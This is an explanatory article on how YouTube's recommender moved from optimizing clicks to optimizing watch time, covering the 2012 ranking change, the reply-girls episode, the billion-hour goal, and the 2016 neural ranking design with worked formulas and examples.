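# YouTube's watch-time optimization and the dispute over recommendation rabbit holes

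## How YouTube chose videos before 2012

YouTube is a video-sharing site that Google bought in 2006. It holds billions of videos, and much of what people watch comes through its recommender, the software that chooses which videos to show on the homepage, beside the current video and in autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Until early 2012, YouTube's engineers tuned the recommender mainly to win clicks. That approach had stopped serving viewers well, so they began tuning it to increase watch time, the minutes people spend watching. The recommenders they built around that goal became the subject of a long public argument over extreme content.

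### Routes to a video, and how YouTube counts them

Viewers can search for a video or pick one from the homepage, which mixes personalized recommendations, news, and videos from channels they subscribe to. During a video, YouTube shows a panel of suggestions, formerly labeled "related videos" and now "Up Next". Viewers also go straight to a channel, open a playlist, follow a shared link, or use a YouTube player on another website.

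YouTube's statistics for uploaders do not cleanly separate these routes. "Browse features" combines the homepage with the subscriptions feed and the viewer's Watch Later list, and "suggested videos" includes links that uploaders put in their video descriptions. The figure for suggested traffic is therefore a close but inexact measure of traffic from the recommender.

YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a video's thumbnail is on the screen for more than a second, whether or not anyone clicks. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a view. It is easy to misread because it can fall while total clicks rise. In an example from YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics*, a video starts with 10,000 impressions, mostly among loyal fans, and a rate of 9 percent, or about 900 clicks. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and a rate of 3.5 percent,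 or about 3,500 clicks.

A view is a playback that YouTube accepts as genuine. YouTube discards what it calls low-quality playbacks, such as one person running the same video in several tabs (*How engagement metrics are counted*). Since August 24, 2026, it has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video starts playing only because a cursor is hovering over it (YouTube, 2026). It now uses "engaged view" for the older measure, which requires a click or a few seconds of watching. View counts from 2011 and 2012 use the older measure. Under either definition, someone who clicks and leaves after ten seconds adds as much to the count as someone who stays for an hour.

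YouTube wants to know whether a visit was worth the viewer's time. It cannot observe that directly, so it optimizes a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in such as clicks or watch time. To find out whether a change to the recommender raises the chosen metric, engineers run an A/B test. They randomly assign viewers to two groups, show each group a different version, and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, they can conclude that the change caused any difference too large to be chance. But the test compares only what they chose to record. If one group clicks 5 percent more than the other, the click counts alone do not show whether its viewers were better served or had to keep clicking to find what they wanted.

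### From one popular list to videos watched together

Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, wrote on the company's blog that in 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity. Everyone got the same list, so a person who mostly watched cooking videos would be offered the latest sports and music. Few people watched the videos on the list. Most viewing came from searches and links people shared elsewhere.

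Search also had limits, because viewers have to know what to ask for and video is hard to search. Google researchers were already working on an alternative. *Video Suggestion and Discovery for YouTube*, by Baluja, Seth and colleagues, treated the site's viewing records as a graph, a network that links each user to the videos they have watched. A random walk through this network goes from a viewer to a video, then to someone else who watched it, then to another video that person watched. Videos where many such walks end are reasonable suggestions for the first viewer, and finding them doesn't require analyzing the videos' content.

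YouTube used the same idea, usually known as collaborative filtering, in what Goodrow considers its first real attempt to recommend the next video well. In *Cristos Goodrow*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained that the engineers observed which videos the same person watched close together and placed those near one another in a "related graph". Videos in the same language clustered together without anyone programming the system to consider language, and so did sports videos and most music.

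Davidson and colleagues, in *The YouTube video recommendation system* (2010), set out how the site turned this into a score. Over a period of usually 24 hours, the system counted how often people watched each pair of videos within the same session, meaning one continuous stretch of use. This is the co-visitation count. On its own it would bring back the old popularity list, since a hit that everybody watches turns up in sessions with nearly everything. So the engineers divided it by a popularity term, in the simplest version the product of the two videos' own counts:

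score(A, B) = c(A, B) / (c(A) × c(B))

Here c(A, B) is the number of sessions that contain both videos, and c(A) and c(B) are the numbers that contain each.

Suppose video A, a baklava recipe, appears in 1,000 of a million sessions. A chart-topping music video appears in 100,000 sessions, 200 of which also contain the recipe. A lesson on handling filo pastry appears in only 500, 50 of which contain the recipe. The music video shares more sessions with the recipe, but its score is 200 / (1,000 × 100,000), or 0.000002, while the pastry lesson's is 50 / (1,000 × 500), or 0.0001, which is fifty times as high. Multiplying each score by the million sessions gives the ratio of actual shared sessions to the number expected by chance, which is 2 for the music video and 100 for the pastry lesson.

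The score is useful only for videos with a fair number of views. A video that one person watched once, in a session that happened to include the recipe, would score 0.001, higher than both of the other videos.

To recommend videos to someone, the system started with videos that person had watched, favorited or liked, and collected the highest-scoring neighbors of each. Because near neighbors tend to be similar to the starting videos, it also collected neighbors of neighbors, out to a limited distance, to add variety. It then ranked the candidates by signs of video quality and by fit with the person's history, and removed some that were too similar to each other.

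Davidson and colleagues reported that recommendations accounted for about 60 percent of all video clicks from the homepage. Recommendations based on co-visitation drew clicks at 207 percent of the rate of the "Most Viewed" list. This is good evidence that personal suggestions attracted more clicks than a common list, but weaker evidence that people liked what they clicked on. The engineers seem to have recognized this difference, because they also tracked session length and a "long" click-through rate, which counted only clicks that led someone to watch a substantial part of the video.

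By then recommendations mattered well beyond the homepage. Zhou, Khemmarat and Gao (2010) collected data from the site and found that search was still the largest source of views overall, but related-video suggestions were the main source for most individual videos. Both can be true if search traffic is concentrated on a fairly small number of videos. *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (2013), an early study of political recommendations on YouTube, cites the same research for the finding that a video's position in the related list was critical to its clicks. An uploader could therefore find an audience by getting a video near the top of the list beside a popular one.

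### Training a model to win clicks

Co-visitation relies on counting. The next step was to train a model to predict what a given viewer would do with a given suggestion. Google's system for this was Sibyl, which it first developed for YouTube recommendations and later also used for advertising and spam detection. *Sibyl*, a set of slides by Canini, Chandra and colleagues, describes how the system worked. One log recorded what the site had displayed to users, and another recorded what users did in response. The system joined the two logs to learn which choices got the best response in which context. The resulting model then decided what to display, and users' responses to those choices were added to the logs.

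In a talk covered by BigDATAwire's *Inside Sibyl, Google’s Massively Parallel Machine Learning Platform* (2014), Tushar Chandra, one of the project's leaders, said his young son found Thomas the Tank Engine videos entirely through the recommended list. Each page the boy saw, with all its recommendations and a record of the outcome, made one training example, and a large Google service could supply hundreds of billions of these. Training began with a rough model and improved it over roughly 10 to 50 rounds. In Chandra's YouTube example, the model predicted the probability of a click. Sibyl probably played a part in what happened next, but this is an inference, because Goodrow's accounts of 2011 do not name the software his team used.

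According to Goodrow in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the team applied machine learning to the recommender to maximize clicks, and views shot up. This looked like a success until the team studied viewers' behavior and saw that they were often hopping quickly from one video to the next instead of settling into long ones.

Goodrow gives the example of a viewer searching for footage of a recent fight. YouTube suggests a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title. The viewer clicks, finds a man in his living room talking about the fight, and leaves to try another video. In a later version of the story, the viewer wants footage of a 2011 Wimbledon match and keeps finding fans in their bedrooms before reaching the tennis.

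In that example, a viewer who finds the match at the first attempt produces one click, while a viewer who goes through three misleading videos first produces four. If visits are scored by clicks, the second counts as four times as good. A model trained on both visits will learn to offer more misleading videos, because each click on one was recorded as a success. Uploaders responded to the same incentive, and some came to depend on it. After the traffic dried up in 2012, one uploader told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make such videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

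YouTube publicly conceded the point in milder terms in March 2012. Its announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, compared choosing videos by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. It added that thumbnails and titles do not always represent a video accurately. The long click-through rate, which engineers were already recording in 2010, would have excluded most visits to the video of the man in his living room, but they had trained the model to raise a different measure.

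### The reply girls

The best-documented abuse of the click-driven system came from a group of uploaders whom other users called the "reply girls". It grew out of a feature that YouTube's *Video Responses* (2006) introduced in May 2006, which let users answer one video with another and placed the answer directly beneath the original. Responses later also appeared in the list of related videos. In the summer of 2011 a Canadian uploader, Alejandra Gaitan, began posting quick replies to popular videos with thumbnails that showed her cleavage, and roughly a dozen others did the same.

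Reporters gave two explanations for the replies' placement. According to LA Weekly, YouTube put a video response "almost automatically" at the top of the suggestions beside the original. In February 2012, the journalist Fruzsina Eördögh reported in *YouTube or boob tube?* that the women copied all the tags, or descriptive keywords, from the video they were answering. The women may have benefited from both. They copied tags mechanically, and when Yogscast, a popular team of video-game commentators, replaced its tags with an insult aimed at the reply girls, they copied the insult and carried on.

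Each of them made between five and fifteen videos a day, some plainly without having watched the video they were replying to. Megan Lee Heart, one of the most successful, had 47 million views by mid-2012. She told LA Weekly that a million views paid about $2,000, and at that rate she would have earned about $94,000. Other uploaders complained that the replies pushed their own videos out of the list. Viewers of Yogscast, which filmed its games in series, could no longer easily find the next episode.

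Many of the people who clicked were annoyed, but they helped the videos by coming back to protest, because every visit counted as a view. HuffPost's *YouTube’s ‘Reply Girls’* quoted Gawker's Max Read, who wrote that a mass of "thumbs down" votes moved a video further up the related list. He thought this made some sense, since a politician's reply to an opponent may be deeply disliked and still be relevant. For the reply girls, it meant that the system treated almost any objection viewers could register as interest. Some users turned to abuse instead, and both Gaitan and Heart reported death threats.

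The March 2012 change hurt the Reply Girls badly. After testing it for two weeks, Gaitan told Eördögh in *YouTube’s traffic still affected by the Reply Girls* that her replies now stayed in the related list for one to five hours, down from a day or two. Her views fell from the hundreds of thousands to the low thousands at best. YouTube retired video responses in September 2013. By then, only four in every million users who saw one clicked on it, according to YouTube's *So long, video responses...Next up*.

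Eördögh's account of the new ranking as YouTube's answer to the reply girls is probably too simple. Goodrow traced the team's doubts about clicks to its work in 2011. The outcry over the reply girls peaked in February 2012, only weeks before YouTube made the change, which it had been testing beforehand. The reply girls may have hastened the change, but they were exploiting a fault that YouTube's engineers had already found in their own data.

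The later dispute concerns the recommenders that YouTube built to raise watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one of them, a two-stage neural system. Critics, including former YouTube engineers, say the recommenders led viewers to more extreme videos than they had set out to find. YouTube denies this and says that what people watch on the site largely reflects preferences they already had.

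## The 2012 change from views to watch time

In September 2011, seven months after he joined YouTube, Goodrow emailed its leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He proposed that, other things being equal, the company's goal should be to increase watch time. He and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, tell the story in *Measure What Matters*, by the investor John Doerr (2018). Goodrow also says there that Jim McFadden, an engineer on the Sibyl team, was building the system that picked what to watch next, which strengthens the link to Sibyl.

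Many colleagues disliked the proposal. Google's search engine is built to send people to other sites as fast as possible, so trying to keep viewers on YouTube seemed to go against the company's principles. The change would also reduce views, the number uploaders followed most closely. And because YouTube then ran ads only before videos, fewer views meant less revenue, at least at first.

Goodrow argued his side with a hypothetical search for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches the knot in a minute, while another is full of jokes, lasts ten minutes, and may leave the viewer unable to tie it. Staff from Google Search would put the one-minute video first. Goodrow wanted the ten-minute video first because he saw YouTube's job as keeping people "engaged and hanging out with us". It took him six months to win the argument.

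YouTube announced the new ranking on its British blog for uploaders on March 12, 2012, and introduced it on March 15. It applied to the related videos beside the player and to recommendations on the homepage. Clicks still counted, but watch time now counted most, and YouTube told uploaders that it didn't matter whether a video lasted a minute or an hour. Soon afterwards, it gave its partners, the uploaders who share in advertising revenue, a downloadable report of their videos' watch time.

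In October 2012, YouTube also began using watch time to rank search results. Until then, hits and likes had largely determined a video's search ranking, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012). YouTube summed up its experiments with the new ranking as "less clicking, more watching".

### The whole session, not just the video

Eric Meyerson, who handled communications with uploaders, gave the fullest public explanation in *YouTube Now*, a post from August 2012. He wrote that YouTube was choosing suggestions to increase the viewer's total time on the site, counting both the next view and "successive views thereafter". A video could therefore do well because of what people watched after it.

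Suppose YouTube can suggest either a ten-minute documentary or a three-minute lesson. Viewers who get the documentary watch six minutes of it on average, then four minutes of other videos. Viewers who get the lesson watch all three minutes, then twelve minutes of other videos. The documentary is watched for longer than the lesson, but the lesson leads to a longer session, fifteen minutes compared with ten.

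It is hard to know how much of those twelve minutes to credit to the lesson, because some viewers would have kept watching whatever YouTube suggested. The lesson's effect is the difference between how long viewers watched after it was suggested and how long the same viewers would have watched after a different suggestion. Engineers can estimate that difference by assigning suggestions at random. If they rely on ordinary viewing records, a video that people happen to watch at the start of long sessions will appear to cause those sessions. Meyerson did not explain how YouTube dealt with this problem.

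The early measurements may also have been cruder than the stated goal. According to MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012), a summary of an Advertising Age report, YouTube had previously tracked the length of a view only up to 30 seconds and was now tracking it up to two or three minutes. If so, the first version rewarded videos for keeping people watching past the opening minutes but treated a five-minute view the same as a fifty-minute one.

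### Fewer views, longer views

Daily views immediately fell by about 20 percent. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising.

Press reports disagree about how much longer people watched each video. Business Insider, citing another trade publication, put the average at four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. That looks like a misreading. 1x57's *YouTube is dropping in monthly views* quotes Advertising Age's wording, which is that the average view had grown "a full minute to four minutes". Softpedia (2012) gives more exact averages of 2.96 minutes in March 2011 and 3.95 a year later. MediaPost dropped the word "view", so its version describes how long the videos were instead of how long people watched them. The measurement firm Comscore (2012) reported a figure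 of six minutes from the same winter, but this is the average length of online videos across all American sites.

Most of these numbers appear to come from comScore's estimates of American viewing at home and at work, in which Google's sites are mainly YouTube. ComScore published the counts for December 2011, and Tubefilter's *November ComScore Rankings Released; Should Google Be Worried?* (2012) has those for July and November 2012. Total minutes are viewers multiplied by minutes per viewer, and minutes per view are total minutes divided by views. The figures for the two Marches are calculated backward from the averages in Softpedia and the totals in MediaPost.

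| Month | Views (billions) | Minutes watched (billions) | Minutes per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | about 13 | about 39 | 2.96 |
| December 2011 | 21.9 | 74 | 3.39 |
| March 2012 | about 15 | 61 | 3.95 |
| July 2012 | 19.5 | 82 | 4.2 |
| November 2012 | 12.1 | 58 | 4.8 |

Minutes watched per view rose throughout, but total minutes watched did not. In March 2012 Americans watched 57 percent more minutes than a year earlier, as Advertising Age reported, but about 18 percent fewer than in December 2011. The decline in views also began too early for the new ranking to explain all of it. A 20 percent drop starting on March 15 would lower March's total views by only about 11 percent, but they were nearly 30 percent below December's. Seasonal habits or YouTube's earlier experiments may explain some of the rest.

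VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* found that minutes per viewer rose 10.9 percent on YouTube between September 2011 and September 2012, compared with 19.8 percent for online video as a whole. These figures cover one country and one month at a time, so they neither confirm nor refute Meyerson's statement that total watch time rose immediately. YouTube's own experiments would be much better evidence, but the company announced only the direction of the result, not its size.

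Meyerson also cited the longer average view as a solid indication that YouTube was recommending more engaging videos. But cutting out mistaken clicks would have raised the average even if nobody had watched anything new. If 100 views average 3.39 minutes and 20 of them are mistaken clicks lasting 15 seconds each, removing those 20 raises the average to about 4.2 minutes, while total watch time falls slightly. Sparing people mistaken clicks is an improvement, but it isn't evidence that they enjoyed the remaining videos more.

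### Does longer watching mean a happier viewer?

YouTube made the change for commercial reasons as well as out of concern for viewers. Meyerson wrote that people watched more than 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day. YouTube wanted some of that time. More watching also meant more chances to show ads, despite the initial loss. A comScore analyst quoted in TweakTown's *YouTube views falling as time spent increases* argued that ads work better on an engaged viewer. Meanwhile, YouTube was replacing a rule that showed an ad about every seven minutes with a formula of hundreds of variables meant to pick the right moment.

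These points don't refute the argument about viewers. Watch time is most informative when people want a particular thing and some videos fail to provide it. If the Wimbledon fan watches twenty minutes of highlights and a few seconds of commentary, the highlights were fairly clearly more worthwhile. Watch time was very probably a better proxy than clicks for what viewers valued.

In Doerr's book, Goodrow goes further, writing that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video, or even two minutes of it, than all of a one-minute video. If that is a definition, no evidence could count against it. By this standard, someone late for a wedding who gives up on the ten-minute video of jokes after two minutes, with the bow tie still undone, is happier than someone who learned the knot in a minute and left. Goodrow answers that viewers who only want the knot will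 choose the short lesson. That is reasonable when a results page lists both videos, but less so if the ranking has pushed the lesson far down the page.

People also keep watching because they are tired, or because stopping takes more effort than continuing. Goodrow accepted this in 2021, when he wrote for YouTube that "not all watchtime is equal" and described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then YouTube was also surveying viewers about their satisfaction.

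YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent. After three months, it had risen above its earlier level, which Goodrow attributed to people finding more satisfying things to watch. So watch time may match viewers' interests in the long run more often than critics suppose. But an engineer who judged the change on three weeks of data would have concluded that it reduced watch time. YouTube kept the change because its staff had already decided, on other grounds, that the videos were bad for the site.

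### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, at a leadership meeting in Los Angeles, YouTube's head of technology, Shishir Mehrotra, announced a target of one billion hours of watch time a day. Just before he went on stage, the executives had settled on the end of 2016 as the deadline because they thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 sounded odd. Goodrow described the target as a tenfold increase, but 4 billion hours a month is about 130 million a day, which would make it closer to eightfold. Mehrotra made the target sound more manageable by pointing out that a billion hours was less than 20 percent of the time the world spent watching television.

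The Information reported that YouTube told employees the target would matter more than other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision. According to Goodrow, his team "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". If a change might slow growth, they estimated by how much and built agreement inside the company before going ahead. An expected loss of watch time therefore did not automatically block a change, as the tabloid decision shows. But Goodrow mentions no similar procedure for changes that raised watch time and might do harm in some other way, a difference that could matter a good deal over hundreds of decisions.

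By 2016 engineers were looking for changes that raised watch time by as little as 0.2 percent, and they found about 150 that year. Together, 150 lasting gains of exactly 0.2 percent would raise watch time by about 35 percent. Goodrow checked the graph every day, including on vacation, and had told Mehrotra that he would resign if YouTube missed the deadline. YouTube reached the target in October 2016, according to Bloomberg. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) announced the milestone the following February and presented the billion hours as a measure of people's enjoyment.

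The journalist Mark Bergen made the target central to a 2019 Bloomberg investigation of how YouTube's leaders handled staff warnings about extreme videos. In a passage quoted in Hmm Daily's *YouTube Is Built to Keep Getting Worse* (2019), Bergen wrote that YouTube set the target and rewrote its recommendation engine to maximize for it. But YouTube had already been ranking suggestions by watch time for eight months when it set the target, which made an existing policy more important. Bergen also wrote, in a passage quoted in BoffoSocko's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, that YouTube was a third of the way to the target when Wojcicki took over in 2014. According to Doerr's book, YouTube was instead nearly a third of the way through the four years it had to reach the target, and was behind schedule.

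Wojcicki kept the target but had doubts about it. She called it "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else", and feared it could do damage if managed badly. She noted that total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the time each one spends. YouTube had been doing well on time per viewer, and she saw more room for growth in attracting new people than in getting teenage boys to watch twice as much. Hmm Daily calculated that a billion hours a day was 18 minutes for each person then online. Some people could still watch for many hours with an average that low, so the total cannot show whether the target harmed anyone.

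Lawyers took up that question in a 2026 Los Angeles trial, in which the plaintiff was a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her attorney questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal, and he replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value (Channels TV, *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction*, 2026). As a description of 2012 to 2016, his answer is hard to reconcile with the subject line of his own email. The jury found that negligence by YouTube and by Meta, the owner of Instagram, was a substantial factor in harming her. YouTube appealed in July (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, 2026). The case was about compulsive use and features such as autoplay, and the jury did not decide whether recommendations led anyone to extreme content.

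### How uploaders responded

Uploaders began guessing at the new rules within months. Some told Meyerson they were shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others said they were padding videos to collect more minutes. He advised against both, because a high completion rate would not help a video that added little to the session, and people would leave a comedy sketch that dragged on.

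His advice was sound but incomplete, because uploaders still had an incentive to make longer videos. If two videos hold their audience equally well from minute to minute, the longer one collects more watch time. *Want to Rank on YouTube Search?*, an uploader's post on the blog Will Video for Food, credits two daily video diarists, CharlesTrippy and Shaytards, with discovering the value of 10- to 15-minute episodes two or three years before the search change. Their fans followed the episodes like a reality show. The post also complains that finding an official video now meant re-sorting the results by views, which few people would think to do.

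The session goal also favored series and playlists, where one video leads to the next. Google (2013) published a case study of the media company VICE, which had tried to increase its watch time, partly by arranging videos for playlist viewing. By May 2013 VICE was averaging 20 million views and 150 million minutes a month, or 7.5 minutes per view. Google chose VICE as a success story, so its results are weak evidence about uploaders in general. Publishers still cared about audience size. Keith Richman, president of the video company Defy Media, told Digiday that an 18-minute average is worthless if only three people are watching.

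It is much less certain that the change made uploads in general longer. Pew Research Center (2012) measured the most popular news videos on YouTube around that time and found that 29 percent lasted a minute or less, half lasted no more than two minutes, and 18 percent ran past five. These figures provide a baseline, but only for popular news, and showing a trend would require a matching count from later years. The rise in minutes per view does not show that uploads grew longer, because a recommender can lengthen the average view by choosing different videos from the same catalogue.

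Advertising makes it harder to tell whether the recommender caused videos to get longer. Once YouTube allowed mid-roll ads, which interrupt a video partway through, a longer video could earn more from each viewer even if YouTube didn't recommend it more. ViewsGrowth's *Watch Time Era*, an unsigned history and a weak source, describes uploaders stretching videos to ten minutes and one second to qualify. A cluster of videos just past the ten-minute mark would be good evidence that uploaders were responding to the ad rule. To detect the recommender's influence, researchers would need to check whether videos that couldn't earn more from mid-roll ads also got longer.

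## How the 2016 deep-learning system predicted watch time

While Goodrow's team worked toward the billion-hour target, YouTube rebuilt its recommender around neural networks. A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a prediction by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic until the predictions fit past examples. Covington and colleagues at Google published the design in 2016. They trained models with about a billion weights on hundreds of billions of examples.

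The recommender had two stages, each with its own network. Candidate generation cut a catalogue of millions of videos to a few hundred that might suit the viewer. Ranking then scored and ordered those few hundred. Google's *Scoring*, a lesson in the company's online course on recommenders, gives two reasons for using two stages. Several candidate generators may contribute to the same list, and their scores may not be comparable. With only a few hundred videos left, the system can also use a more complex model that takes in more information about each one. The arrangement let YouTube keep older sources of candidates, such as the co-visitation system of 2010, alongside the new network.

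### Choosing a few hundred candidates

The candidate network predicted which of about a million videos the viewer would watch next. It used up to 50 recent watches and 50 recent searches, as well as the viewer's region, device, age, gender and login status.

A video's ID number carries no information about what the video is like, so the network replaced each ID with an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that training adjusts. Videos that people watched in similar circumstances ended up with similar embeddings, much as the older system placed such videos close together in its related graph. The system also split searches into single words and pairs of neighboring words, and gave each word and pair an embedding. The network averaged the embeddings of the viewer's watches and, separately, those of the searches, then added the other information and passed everything through its layers. The output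 was another list of 256 numbers, u, which represented the viewer at that moment.

Each video i also had an output list, v_i. The network calculated the probability that the viewer would watch video i next as

P(i) = exp(v_i · u) / Σ_j exp(v_j · u)

The product v_i · u multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the video suits the viewer. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all videos makes the probabilities add up to one. If there were only three videos, with products of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent.

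Calculating that sum over a million videos for every training example would have taken too long, so the engineers compared the video the person had watched with a few thousand others drawn at random, and corrected for the sampling. This made training more than 100 times faster. When someone opened the homepage, the system didn't need to calculate probabilities, because the video with the largest product always has the highest probability. It only had to find the videos whose lists had the largest products with u. Standard software can do this nearest-neighbor search approximately within the tens of milliseconds available.

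The engineers counted a completed watch as a success when training the network. YouTube also had thumbs-up ratings and survey answers, but completed watches were far more plentiful, especially for obscure videos. Covington and colleagues acknowledged the drawback of this choice, writing that they "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction".

Covington and colleagues also found that a model can get better at prediction while getting worse at recommendation. After a user searches for Taylor Swift, the next video they watch will most likely be one from the search results page, so a network given that search as input will fill the homepage with those results. This did very badly in live tests, so the engineers withheld the order of the searches from the network so that it could not single out the latest one. They call next-watch prediction a "surrogate problem", one that engineers solve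 in the hope that the solution will carry over to the real task. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal in their live tests but was very hard to evaluate using past data.

Several other decisions concerned which watches to learn from:

- The engineers included watches from all of YouTube, even from players on other websites. If they had used only watches that came from recommendations, new videos would have struggled to surface.
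- They took the same number of examples from each viewer, so that a small group of very active people would not dominate the training.
- They asked the network to predict the next watch from earlier ones, instead of filling in a watch removed at random from the middle of a person's history. People usually watch a series in order, and they often discover a musical genre through its most popular artists before moving on to smaller niches.

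One input, which the engineers called "example age", corrected a bias toward the past. It measured how long ago a recorded watch took place, not how old the video was. Training covered several weeks of viewing. If nobody watched a song for 26 days and then 1,000 people a day watched it for two days, it would average only about 71 watches a day over the 28 days. A network without dates would treat the song as a minor one. With example age as an input, the network could learn that the song was popular only in the most recent examples. When making recommendations, the system set example age to zero so that the prediction applied to the present.

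Adding layers and inputs also made the network's predictions significantly more precise on viewing data held back from training. With no hidden layers between input and output, the network performed about as well as the system it replaced, which used matrix factorization, a simpler way of representing viewers and videos as lists of numbers. *PLUM* (2025), by He, Heldt and colleagues, reports that YouTube has since added a language model that generates codes for candidate videos.

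### Turning clicks and seconds into a score

The ranking network used hundreds of inputs about the video, the viewer and the viewer's history with the video. The most useful inputs described what the viewer had done with the same video or similar ones, such as how many videos they had watched from the same channel. The network also used recent impressions, so a video that someone had just been shown and ignored would tend to rank lower on their next visit.

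The network scored each impression separately, and the system sorted the candidates by score. According to Covington and colleagues, engineers kept adjusting the ranking formula in live tests, but it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression. This is the average number of seconds people would spend watching a video if YouTube showed them its thumbnail, counting those who don't click as zero.

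To estimate watch time, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the probability p that each impression leads to a click. Training reduces the sum of the penalties, which are −log p for each clicked impression and −log(1 − p) for each unclicked one. The engineers weighted the penalty for each clicked impression by T_i, the number of seconds the person then watched, and the penalty for each unclicked one by 1.

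Take N impressions that look identical to the model, k of which led to clicks. The total penalty is

−(ΣT_i) log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when

p / (1 − p) = ΣT_i / (N − k)

The left-hand side is the odds. Because of the weights, p is no longer the probability of a click, but the odds now have a useful meaning. The true average watch time per impression, E[T], is ΣT_i / N. If P is the click rate, k/N, then dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N gives

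odds = E[T] / (1 − P)

When clicks are rare, 1 − P is close to one and the odds are close to the expected watch time. Zhan, Pei and colleagues work through the same derivation in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) with a click rate of about 1 percent, which makes the odds about 1 percent higher than the expected watch time. The network's last layer outputs the logarithm of the odds, so the system takes the exponential of that output to estimate watch time in seconds.

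In the following example, two videos each receive 1,000 impressions. Video A has an enticing thumbnail but disappoints most people who click on it. Video B attracts fewer clicks, but its viewers watch for five minutes.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Seconds watched per click | 30 | 300 |
| Total seconds watched | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Odds with every weight set to 1 | 100/900 = 0.11 | 40/960 = 0.04 |
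| Odds with clicks weighted by seconds | 3,000/900 = 3.33 | 12,000/960 = 12.5 |
| True seconds per impression | 3.0 | 12.0 |

A model trained on clicks alone would rank A first, because its odds of a click are more than twice as high as B's. The weighted model ranks B first by a wide margin, and its estimates for both are roughly right. The example shows the same change YouTube made in 2012, now built into the network's training.

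The approximation still slightly favors videos that attract clicks. A video with a 20 percent click rate and a true average of 10 seconds would score 12.5, the same as B, even though people spend less time on it than on B. At the click rates of 3.5 and 9 percent in YouTube's example for uploaders, the score would overstate watch time by about 4 and 10 percent. That is enough to change the order of two videos with similar watch times, but not to put A ahead of B.

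A larger difference from the policy Meyerson described in 2012 is that T_i leaves out the views that follow. If the documentary and the lesson in the earlier example attracted clicks equally often, the 2016 score would rank the documentary first, even though the lesson led to a longer session. YouTube may have accounted for later viewing in the adjustments that Covington and colleagues leave unspecified. The published formula estimates the response to one thumbnail at a time and doesn't optimize a sequence of videos.

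### The pull toward long videos

Scoring videos by seconds watched gives longer ones an advantage, as the 2012 ranking did. Google's course lists overly long content and clickbait as risks when choosing what a recommender should score. Zhan and colleagues measured the effect on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, where impressions shifted steadily toward longer videos over 11 months. They attribute the shift to the platform's goal of increasing watch time.

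Part of this shift follows from the goal, but Zhan and colleagues argue that weighting by seconds also distorts the predictions. Examples with long watch times have more influence on training, so the model fits them well and makes larger errors on short ones. Long videos then receive extra impressions, which produce more training examples with long watch times.

The proposed remedy was to predict how long a person would watch a video relative to other viewings of videos of similar length, then convert that prediction into seconds. In a 24-hour live test, this method raised total watch time by 0.746 percent over a model that predicted seconds directly. The test assigned 5 percent of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people, to each method. A version of YouTube's weighted method also beat the direct model, but by less. So at least some of the preference for long videos was probably a mistake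 even if the only goal was to increase watch time.

Kuaishou's version of the method differed from YouTube's. Its videos fill the screen and start without a click, so Zhan and colleagues counted the longest 40 percent of viewings as "clicks". With a share that large, the odds are far from expected watch time, so they corrected the estimate by multiplying the odds by 0.6, the remaining share. Their results identify a way YouTube's ranking could have rewarded uploaders for length even without extra advertising revenue, but they don't show how strongly it favored long videos in 2016.

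### How well the predictions worked

Covington and colleagues tested the ranking network on impressions from the day after its training data ended. They paired a video the viewer had clicked with one the same viewer had seen on the same page and ignored. If the network gave the ignored video the higher score, they counted all the time the viewer had spent on the clicked video as mispredicted. The loss was the mispredicted share of total watch time. For example, if the network ranked one pair correctly and another incorrectly, and the viewer had watched the clicked videos for ten and five minutes respectively, the loss would be a third.

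The loss measured the share of watch time in pairs where the model ranked the wrong video first. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 50 percent. A model with no hidden layers had a loss of 41.6 percent, and the best network tested, with three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units, reduced it to 34.6 percent.

The researchers then trained the same three-layer network with equal weights for clicked and unclicked impressions, so that it predicted clicks instead of watch time. The loss rose by 4.1 percent. They don't say whether this means percentage points, which would make the loss 38.7 percent, or a proportional increase, which would make it about 36 percent. Either way, the weighting helped the network predict watch time. That result was close to inevitable because the test measured errors in seconds of watch time. It can't show whether ranking by watch time served viewers better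 than ranking by clicks.

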